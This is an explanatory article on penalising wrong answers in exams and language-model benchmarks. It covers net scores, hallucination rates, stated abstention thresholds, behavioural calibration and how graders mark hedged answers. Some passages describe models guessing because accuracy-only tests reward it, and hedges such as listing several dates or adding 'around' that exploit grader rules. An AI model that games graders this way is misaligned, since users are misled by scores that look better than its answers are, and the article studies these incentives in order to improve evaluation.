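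In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), the psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel pointed out that under the correction, a candidate who wants the highest expected score never loses by answering, yet exam instructions typically discouraged guessing. Candidates who disliked risk, misjudged their own knowledge or followed the instructions literally would leave out questions they should have answered. Two candidates with equal knowledge could then get different scores because one was bolder. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommended counting only right answers, because that rule gives everyone the same simple reason to answer every question.

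Later evidence from real exams supports their concern. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (2020), by Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski, compared results before and after Chile dropped the penalty from its national university entrance exam. Women had skipped more questions than men under the penalty. After it was removed, the gap in skipping shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among strong candidates. The SAT also dropped its penalty in 2016.

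The threshold formula also applies to language models, but the traditional penalty is too small for open questions. It is set to cancel the expected gain from a blind guess, which is tiny when there is no short list of options. If the 365 possible dates count as the options for a birthday, the penalty is 1/364 of a point, and a model with a 5% chance of being right would still gain on average by answering. A useful penalty on open questions has to reflect the harm a wrong answer does.

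The case for abolishing penalties applies even less well to language models. Exam boards want to measure knowledge, so a candidate's attitude to risk distorts their results, and nobody relies on the wrong answers afterwards. Because people do rely on a chatbot's answers, whether it abstains at the right times is part of its quality, and a score that doesn't reflect this omits something users need to know.

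There is little reason to expect models to share the exam candidates' caution. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the highest average reward, so training with a penalty should teach a model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above the threshold, however unpleasant a loss might feel to a person. In practice, a trained model may answer too often or too rarely. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9.

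### Two OpenAI models under a penalty

A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. With a penalty of L per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L percentage points and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The two are equal when 49L = 2, so o4-mini loses its lead once L passes about 0.04. At that penalty, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above about 4%, so even someone who would accept 19 wrong answers for each right one should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

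| Error penalty (L) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

The penalty at which GPT-5-mini and o4-mini score equally varies between runs. When Kalai and colleagues ran both models themselves, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher and its error rate 56 points higher. With those gaps, the scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.08 per wrong answer, which is twice the earlier figure but still very small.

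When L is 1, the score is the *net score*, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Both models score lower than a program that always prints "I don't know". Giving half a point for each abstention produces the same ranking, with the program at 50, gpt-5-thinking-mini at 48 and o4-mini at 24.5.

This result follows from the penalty. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t. That accuracy was 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, both below the 50% that a penalty of 1 requires. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a user is better off without either model's answers to these questions.

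Both models would probably score well above zero on questions easier than SimpleQA's. gpt-5-thinking-mini's score of −4 reflects both its knowledge and how well it chooses when to answer. With the same knowledge, it might have scored above zero by abstaining on the questions where its confidence was lowest.

Penalties also change which techniques are worth adopting. Kalai and colleagues' answer-twice safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four frontier models but raised their net scores, although the prompts in this test didn't mention a penalty. The last column of the table gives the penalty above which the safeguard raises the net score. This threshold equals the accuracy lost divided by the errors avoided.

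| Model | Accuracy: without → with safeguard | Net score: without → with safeguard | Safeguard pays when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | about 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | about 0.3 |

For GPT-5, a loss of seven points in accuracy becomes a gain of 23 in net score.

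### Why no single penalty suits every use

Choosing a penalty means judging how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and engineers had to make similar judgements well before chatbots. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters and can reject unclear ones, leaving them to a person. Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts the most probable reading only if its probability is above a threshold, which depends on how bad errors and rejections are. For a given number of rejections, no other rule produces fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Chow's paper as an early source for penalising errors to control abstention.

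The same reasoning gives L for any use whose costs are known. Let c be the value of a correct answer, a the value of an abstention and w the value of a wrong answer. Then

L = (a − w)/(c − a).

Suppose a correct answer saves a user 10 minutes, a wrong one loses her 30 minutes and an abstention does neither. The penalty should be 30/10 = 3, and the model should answer if it is at least 75% sure. If an abstention instead loses her 5 minutes because she has to look elsewhere, then compared with abstaining, a wrong answer loses 25 minutes and a correct one saves 15. The penalty becomes 25/15, or about 1.7, and the threshold drops to about 63%. Abstaining usually takes some of the user's time, and ignoring that time makes the threshold too high.

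Some wrong answers do much more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Overstating the lift's limit is also more dangerous than understating it, but a single penalty is the same for both errors. A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds may want the model to answer at 20% confidence, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want 99%, which corresponds to a penalty of 99. OpenAI's guideline that no answer is better than a wrong one is consistent with any positive penalty, so it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

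A fixed penalty therefore favours models built for one kind of use. The OpenAI preprint notes that if the threshold isn't stated, only a model that is always correct can be best at every threshold. It also warns that developers would struggle to agree on the right penalty, much as students might complain about an exam that deducted an unspecified number of points. Publishing the shares of right and wrong answers separately avoids part of the dispute, since readers can then apply their own penalty, as with the two OpenAI models above. However, those shares can't show how a model would have behaved if the penalty had been stated.

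### Net scores on leaderboards and in system cards

Penalised scoring has spread since Kalai and colleagues surveyed leaderboards in mid-2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. The benchmark's main measure was the Omniscience Index, which is the net score under another name:

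100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it always abstains. In the original tests, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, which is only slightly better than always abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis with 33.

The company replaced the questions in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

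At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. But Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

A net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68% mean that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. It would rank above Carbon for any penalty below about 0.5. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Which of these two models leads therefore depends on the choice of L = 1, just as the ranking of OpenAI's older pair depended on a tiny penalty.

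Developers have also begun to report net scores in system cards, the documents released with new models that describe their test results. Kalai and colleagues credit the "net score" to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's comparison of its two small models draws on the GPT-5 system card, and readers can use its figures to calculate the score for any penalty.

Kalai and colleagues consider a 50% threshold arguably better than the usual threshold of zero, but not appropriate everywhere. It is low for many uses, because under a net score a model that is 51% sure should still answer, although it will be wrong on nearly half of such questions. A model can have a high net score and still give many false answers, as Fable 5.1's 22% shows.

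### What the "hallucination rate" counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it calculates by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly on the questions it fails to get right, not on all questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a reported accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% is a share of the 43% of responses that were not correct, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 6%. Its net score, correct minus wrong, would be about 20. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, so by its definition the hallucination rate would be 37%.

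The same arithmetic reproduces other published scores. VentureBeat reported an accuracy of 54%, a hallucination rate of 88% and an index of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of the benchmark. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40.5% of all questions. Subtracting that from 54% gives 13.5, which matches the reported index, allowing for rounding.

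Net scores mix knowledge with restraint, whereas the hallucination rate is meant to isolate restraint by counting only questions the model did not answer correctly. But it can be a poor guide to how many false answers a user will see. A model that gets 90% of questions right, gets 9% wrong and abstains on 1% has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model that gets 10% right, gets 45% wrong and abstains on 45% has a rate of 50%, although it gives five times as many false answers.

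A low rate also doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than frontier models usually have.

The hallucination rate, not the net score, feeds into Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and "non-hallucination", which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. A model that answered nothing would get all 5 points for non-hallucination and none for accuracy, while one with o4-mini's SimpleQA results would get about 2.5 points in total.

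The combination can also give models that already answer most questions correctly almost no credit for another correct answer. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, with 10 abstentions or partial answers, for a hallucination rate of 22/32, or 69%. Suppose it got one of those ten right and changed nothing else. Its hallucination rate would rise to 22/31, or 71%, although it had given no more false answers. The extra accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.11. Because the published figures are rounded, the true effect on the index could be a tiny gain or a tiny loss, whereas the net score would rise by a full point.

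## Telling the model how errors are scored

Graders have usually applied error penalties only when adding up the scores, so models answer without being told the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question. They call a question an *open rubric* if it makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and a closed rubric otherwise.

### Why a hidden penalty is unfair

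As calculated earlier, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average by answering if wrong answers carry no penalty, and loses 0.6 if the penalty is 3 points. But if the question reads the same in both cases, the model has no basis for answering in one and abstaining in the other. Whichever it does, it will average 0.6 points less than the better choice under one of the two rules. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores because one happens to behave in the way the grader's rule rewards.

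An open rubric removes this conflict. The OpenAI preprint suggests adding an instruction to each question to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t, followed by the points for a correct answer, a mistake and "I don't know". For ordinary accuracy scoring, the instruction would ask for a best guess, as in an exam. The model with a 60% chance of being right can then answer when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when they lose 3 points. A single model can be best at every threshold, so developers have less reason to argue about which one a test should use, and the preprint suggests that it could even be chosen at random.

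Telling models how they will be scored can change their ranking even when wrong answers carry no penalty. In Kalai and colleagues' test, described earlier, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8% when the prompt stated that abstaining would earn nothing. This put it ahead of o4-mini, which rarely abstained anyway and scored 20.6% without the statement and 20.2% with it. If test prompts state the scoring rule, a developer could therefore keep a model cautious by default without falling behind on accuracy.

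The preprint also recommends adding stated thresholds to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, instead of creating more hallucination tests, which rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

### Behavioural calibration

A model is *behaviourally calibrated* if, at every stated threshold, it answers exactly the questions where its chance of being right is above the threshold. The term comes from the OpenAI preprint, where the definition mistakenly has the model say "I don't know" when its chance is above the threshold instead of below it.

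Behavioural calibration, unlike ordinary calibration, does not require the model to state its confidence, for example by telling a user that it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. A tester can audit behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows invented results for a model that passes this audit on a 1,000-question test.

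| Stated threshold (t) | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 495 | 105 |
| 0.75 | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 285 | 15 |

When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the model stops answering 150 questions. It had answered 90 of them (60%) correctly, which is between the two thresholds, as it should be. When the threshold rises to 0.9, the model stops answering another 150, and it had answered 80% of those correctly. If it had answered 95% of them correctly, it would be abstaining too often, because 95% is above the new threshold.

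The accuracy of a model's attempted answers can be above the threshold even if the model ignores the threshold, so checking accuracy alone isn't enough. A model that answers the same 600 questions at every threshold and gets 495 right has an accuracy of 82.5%. That is above 0.75, but at that threshold it scores 495 − (3 × 105) = 180 points. The model in the table scores 405 − (3 × 45) = 270, because it leaves out its weakest answers. At a threshold of 0.9, where the penalty is 9, the model that ignores the threshold scores −450 and the model in the table scores 150.

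A model can be behaviourally calibrated without being very accurate. If a model gets 40% of questions right but can't distinguish those questions from the rest, it passes the audit by answering everything when the threshold is below 0.4 and nothing when it is above. Its scores would be poor, so a tester needs to look at the scores as well as the audit. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will fail the audit even if it applies the threshold correctly to that estimate, because the definition refers to the real chance.

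### Four frontier models with the rule hidden and stated

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to find out which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard against false answers. They used the answer-twice safeguard described earlier, in which the model itself judges whether its two answers are consistent.

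The team asked all 4,326 SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring, then again with the rule stated. Under the stated rules, abstaining earned 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results as penalty scores averaged over all questions. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

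| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every score when the scoring rule was hidden and had no penalty for errors, but raised every score when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the safeguard, while closed accuracy tests discourage it.

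However, those two columns differ in both the penalty and whether the model knows about it. The column for a hidden penalty of 1, which repeats the net scores given earlier, separates these effects by applying the penalty without telling the model. The safeguard raised those scores too, and for three of the models the gain was larger than when the prompt stated the penalty. So at L = 1, the penalty makes the safeguard worth adopting whether or not the model knows about it.

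Stating the rule in the prompt did improve the models' scores when they had no safeguard. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the rule helped about as much as the safeguard did when the rule was hidden, and it doesn't require generating a second answer and comparing the two.

Abstaining is pointless under a stated rule with no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard for this case and had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 come from that choice. The original safeguard would probably have lowered accuracy here, as it did when the rule was hidden. A system that knows the rule can reasonably use a different procedure, but the experiment doesn't show that one safeguard helps at every penalty.

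At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. When abstaining was worth 75% of the credit, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, so none of the four was behaviourally calibrated. The models still abstained too little, although Kalai and colleagues report that they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one.

Some of the improvement at L = 1 may have come from the mere mention of abstaining. A prompt that offers credit for "I don't know" also reminds the model that this is an acceptable reply, which could raise abstention regardless of the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines whether the threshold affects decisions once the prompt has mentioned abstention. In the *Nature* experiment, the prompts with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 all offer credit for abstaining, so the rise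 in abstention across them suggests that the threshold matters too.

The experiment wasn't designed to compare the models. The team used default settings and didn't equalise how much computing each model used. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the team's code, lists costs from $154 for Claude Opus 4.5 to $950 for Grok 4. It also lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5, so it is unclear which version the team tested. The questions all have short factual answers, and a consistency check may work less well on longer answers, which can differ in many harmless ways.

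### Six older models on multiple-choice questions

The idea of telling a model how its answers will be scored predates the *Nature* paper. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three companies. The four-option questions came from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions; MMLU, a general-knowledge test; and GPQA. The prompt listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, with an instruction to score as high as possible.

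Under the strictest of the main rules, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so a model should have answered only if it was at least 89% sure. Under the most lenient, a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, which lowered the threshold to 11%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should have answered every question.

Telling the models the strict rule barely helped. On GPQA, it raised the average score across the six models from −3.66 to −3.47, whereas abstaining on every question would have scored 0. Telling them the lenient rule slightly lowered the average, because they sometimes abstained when they had nothing to gain by it.

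Wu and colleagues also tried a rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never gain points, so the best policy was to abstain every time. On GPQA, the models abstained on only 6% to 42% of questions.

The team then tested the bet without a question. The models chose among four options, such as boxes, with no information about which was correct, and the prompt stated the same kinds of payoff. When answering could only lose points, the models now abstained in 93% to 99% of cases. They could evaluate a bet on its own, but they mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own chances.

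Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by dividing the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the probability that the answer is right, and use that probability to decide whether to submit it. One version described all the steps in a single prompt. The other, called *prompt chaining*, used a separate prompt for each step and passed each result to the next. The table gives average scores for the six models when a wrong answer lost 8 points.

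| Test | Stakes not stated | Stakes stated | Steps in one prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Listing the steps in one prompt made little difference, but putting them in separate prompts helped a lot. The average score on GPQA was still well below the 0 points a model would get from never answering. Separate prompts also lowered scores under the lenient rules, because the models abstained on some questions where a blind guess would have gained points on average. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to abstain in such cases.

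Models that reason before answering had the same problem. With a penalty of 8 for wrong answers on GPQA, OpenAI's o3-mini scored −1.69 when the prompt didn't mention the stakes and −1.74 when it did. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from −1.68 to −1.41. Separate prompts raised o3-mini's score to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's to −0.23.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The *Nature* results are somewhat more encouraging, but the two experiments used different questions and mostly different penalties, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved.

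### Later tests with rising penalties

A more recent paper, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), is less encouraging. It reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty for errors rose, so their scores fell sharply. The drop was especially steep on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where models make many mistakes. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

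This seems to conflict with the finding that four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds. One possible reason is that the prompts in the *Nature* experiment offered credit for abstaining, whereas the prompts in this one described a penalty for errors. The two rules are mathematically equivalent, but models may respond to them differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, found the decision to answer far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

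If that holds generally, a test's result depends on its wording as well as on the model, and a tester should try both forms before concluding that a model ignores the stakes. However, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check that used penalties instead of abstention credit. The questions may also explain part of the difference. SimpleQA asks for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, while GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam often require long reasoning, which can leave a model confident in a wrong conclusion.

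### Why a model may misjudge the stakes

To follow a stated penalty for wrong answers, a model has to estimate its chance of being right, work out how high that chance must be to justify answering, and abstain if its estimate is lower. Experiments that test these steps separately have found problems with each.

Poor confidence estimates are the hardest to fix with a better prompt, and an overconfident model will answer too often even if it does everything else correctly. Wu and colleagues compared asking for the estimate with a prompt that included the model's reasoning and answer against asking with one that included only the letter of the chosen option. Leaving out the reasoning made the estimates better calibrated and raised the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons, probably because rereading its own argument makes a model more confident even when the argument is wrong.

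Some prompts also leave the model to calculate the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a study of 11 frontier models, uses a prompt that awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 100 for a wrong one, and asks for the answer that maximises the expected reward. The model has to work out that it should be more than 99% sure before answering. The instruction proposed in the OpenAI preprint gives the threshold as well as the points.

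The arithmetic is easy for a language model, but models often don't attempt it. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini classify the responses by whether they calculated an expected value. Such calculations were much more common when the task was split into separate prompts than when it was given in one. In one response without a calculation, the model was 95% confident, and it stood to gain 1 point for a correct answer or lose 8 for a wrong one. It declined to answer because it reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − (0.05 × 8) = 0.55, so it should have answered.

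A model can also have a usable estimate and not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the researchers applied the optimal rule themselves to each model's stated confidence, discarding any answer below the threshold. This could raise scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models' own decisions didn't reflect. The penalty had little effect on stated confidence or accuracy, as one would hope, since a harsher rule doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right.

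Training may explain why models fail to act on stated penalties. A model loses nothing by ignoring a penalty in a prompt. If its training rewarded answering but never abstaining, the penalty has to override a well-established habit of answering. On this view, developers would also need to include stated penalties in the training reward, though early attempts have had mixed results.

If the model makes good estimates but doesn't act on them, a developer can leave the decision to a short program that compares the model's stated confidence with the threshold, though the program will make the same mistakes as the model if the estimates are poor. The results with separate prompts suggest that both problems are common, because dividing up the task recovered many of the lost points on GPQA but still left the average far below zero.

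### Whether obedience in a test carries over to use

The main objection to open rubrics is that people don't tell chatbots how errors will be scored. Someone who asks about a drug dose will not add that a wrong answer loses 99 points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow every threshold in a test and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't contain one.

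Stating the scoring rule can still help even if models don't apply it to prompts that leave it out. When a test scores accuracy without telling the model, the model has to guess by default to rank well, and it then guesses by default with users too. If the instructions state when wrong answers carry no penalty, the model can guess there and remain cautious elsewhere. GPT-5-mini did this, abstaining on most SimpleQA questions by default but on only 1.5% when told that abstentions earned nothing.

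But the same result supports the objection. If one sentence can switch a cautious model into guessing, a developer could presumably train a model that guesses by default and becomes cautious when given a scoring rule. That model would do well on open-rubric tests without benefiting its users. Open rubrics remove a reason to build models that guess, but the reason to build models that are cautious by default would have to come from users, a company's own standards or tests that don't announce their scoring.

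The objection is weaker where someone other than the user can set the threshold. The preprint suggests that the statement could go in the system message, the standing instruction a company gives a model before any user's question. A pharmacy could set a threshold of 0.99 there once, and its customers would never see it. A test with stated thresholds measures an ability the pharmacy needs.

In most conversations, the situation implies the stakes. Wu and colleagues give the example of a medical question, where a mistake could be far more harmful for a patient with several other illnesses than for an otherwise healthy one. A doctor would infer this from the patient's notes. A model would have to do the same and then choose a suitable threshold, and Wu and colleagues leave open how well models can do that. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests with penalties suited to each question could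 measure this ability, though they note that different harms are hard to assess.

None of these experiments measures whether models that follow stated thresholds also give fewer false answers in ordinary conversation. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them with stated penalties, and comparing their answers to questions that don't mention scoring. A benchmark could also ask every question both with and without the scoring rule, which would show whether a model is cautious only when the rule is stated. But scoring the answers given without the rule would still require a penalty for errors, so the benchmark's designers would again have to decide how large that penalty should be.

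## Hedged, vague and multiple answers

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader can tell which answers are wrong. That is easy when a model gives only one date. But a grader can count a hedged answer as right, wrong or an abstention, depending on its instructions, and that choice can change the score by as much as the penalty does.

### One question, four hedges

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions. One of them asks for the day, month and year of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's birth, which was 24 June 1896. A model with doubts about the date could hedge in four ways:

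- It could add a verbal qualifier: "I think it was 24 June 1896."
- It could be less specific: "It was in 1896."
- It could offer several candidates: "It was 24 June or 26 June 1896."
- It could write a long paragraph about Racim's life and work that leaves out the date.

The table shows what each reply earns from three graders. The first, exact matching, compares the whole reply with the reference answer. The second, "any mention", checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply. The third is a language model that follows SimpleQA's written instructions. The last column converts the third grader's marks into points, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

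| Reply | Exact match | Any mention | SimpleQA's instructions | Points when L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24 June 1896" | 1 | 1 | Correct | 1 |
| With "I think" | 0 | 1 | Correct | 1 |
| "In 1896" | 0 | 0 | Not attempted | 0 |
| "24 June or 26 June 1896" | 0 | 1 | Incorrect | −3 |
| Paragraph without the date | 0 | 0 | Not attempted | 0 |

Exact matching gives no credit for a hedged answer, so a model scores best by stating only its most likely date. The any-mention grader instead rewards lists. Suppose a model gives 24 June a 50% chance and 26 June a 30% chance. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, naming only 24 June loses 1 point on average (0.5 − 1.5), while naming both dates gains 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6). The second date reflects no new information, but adding it means the grader rewards an answer the model should have withheld. A model with only the year right could still be marked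 correct by listing all 366 days of 1896.

Model judges can have the same weakness if their instructions are loose. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference. A judge could reasonably decide that "24 June or 26 June" covers 24 June.

### What SimpleQA's instructions say about hedges

In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues tell the grader to mark a response correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Expressing uncertainty doesn't change the grade. In their example, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that gives Malia and Sasha but admits to being unsure is correct, and one that gives a wrong name after "I think" is incorrect. A response that offers three possible pairs of names is also incorrect, even though one pair is right.

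Haas and colleagues changed the rule for lists. To find responses that the original grader marked inconsistently, they ran it ten times on each response, with a setting that made its output more random, and read those whose marks varied most. Some were soft refusals. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department (seven), one model replied that the show gives no exact number but makes clear that it was a very long time. The grader was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt.

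Under the revised instructions, a response may mention several candidates if it identifies one as the most likely, and the grader marks that one. A response that lists several without choosing one counts as not attempted. "24 June or 26 June 1896" therefore moves from −3 points to 0 in the last column of the table. Haas and colleagues wanted listing guesses to bring no benefit, and under ordinary accuracy scoring it now brings none. But "24 June or 26 June" now scores the same as "I don't know", even though it gives the reader much more information.

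Vague numbers are graded more leniently. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, both versions of the instructions mark "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. If incorrect answers carry a 3-point penalty, a model avoids it by adding "around", although both replies give the reader much the same wrong idea.

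The mark for "In 1896" is less certain than the table suggests. It fits Wei and colleagues' definition of not attempted, since it leaves out part of the reference answer without contradicting it. Yet in their examples, the answer "Malia" is incorrect unless the response also admits to not knowing the second name, in which case it is not attempted. When they reviewed human answers that the grader had marked incorrect, some gave only part of what was asked, such as the year when the question asked for a month and year. The shorter instructions in *Cortex* class incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted, so a judge could put "In 1896" under either heading.

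Published labels add to the confusion. The "Hedged" column in Haas and colleagues' results, with 64.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives the share of questions each model did not attempt. It therefore excludes answers that began with "I think" and then named a date.

### Partial credit for less detail

If "In 1896" earns no credit, a model that can reliably give the year but has only a 20% chance of naming the right day will still score higher on average by naming a day, unless wrong answers are penalized. OpenAI's preprint notes that bluffs are often specific in this way, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would be honest. Many newer graders keep this incentive. For example, the judge prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives 1 for a complete, accurate answer and 0 for everything else, including partly correct answers and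 refusals.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed an alternative in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024). They compare each response with a list of reference answers, ordered from most to least specific, and measure whether it matches any of them and how detailed the match is. The next table uses invented credits and probabilities to show how such a scheme changes the best reply about Racim.

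| Reply | Credit if right | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1896 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| June 1896 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1896 | 0.4 | 90% | 0.36 |
| The 19th century | 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 |

This model should answer "1896", which roughly matches the extent of its knowledge. A model that is more than 60% sure of the day should always name the day, because no coarser reply can earn more than 0.6. But the credits have to fall steeply enough as answers become less specific. If the year alone earned 0.9, a model that was certain of the year and 80% sure of the day would score higher on average by giving only the year, and the scheme would reward evasive answers.

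How much detail a grader should demand depends on the question. Haas and colleagues set a separate margin for each numerical answer. For the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and they accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. That range includes 8,333, which the original grader had marked as incorrect. They require an exact match for small counts and identifiers.

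### Model judges and honest qualifiers

SimpleQA's instructions tell the judge to disregard qualifiers, but judges don't always do so. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers added an expression of doubt to one copy of each answer and an expression of certainty to another, without changing the content, and asked five models to judge all the versions against the reference answers. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

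| Judge | Plain answer | Same answer with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |

Four of the five model judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers expressed doubt. GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers, so expressing doubt made it stricter in general. Doubt made little difference to human judges. On a sample of 100 answers, they agreed with the earlier verdicts 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for those expressing doubt.

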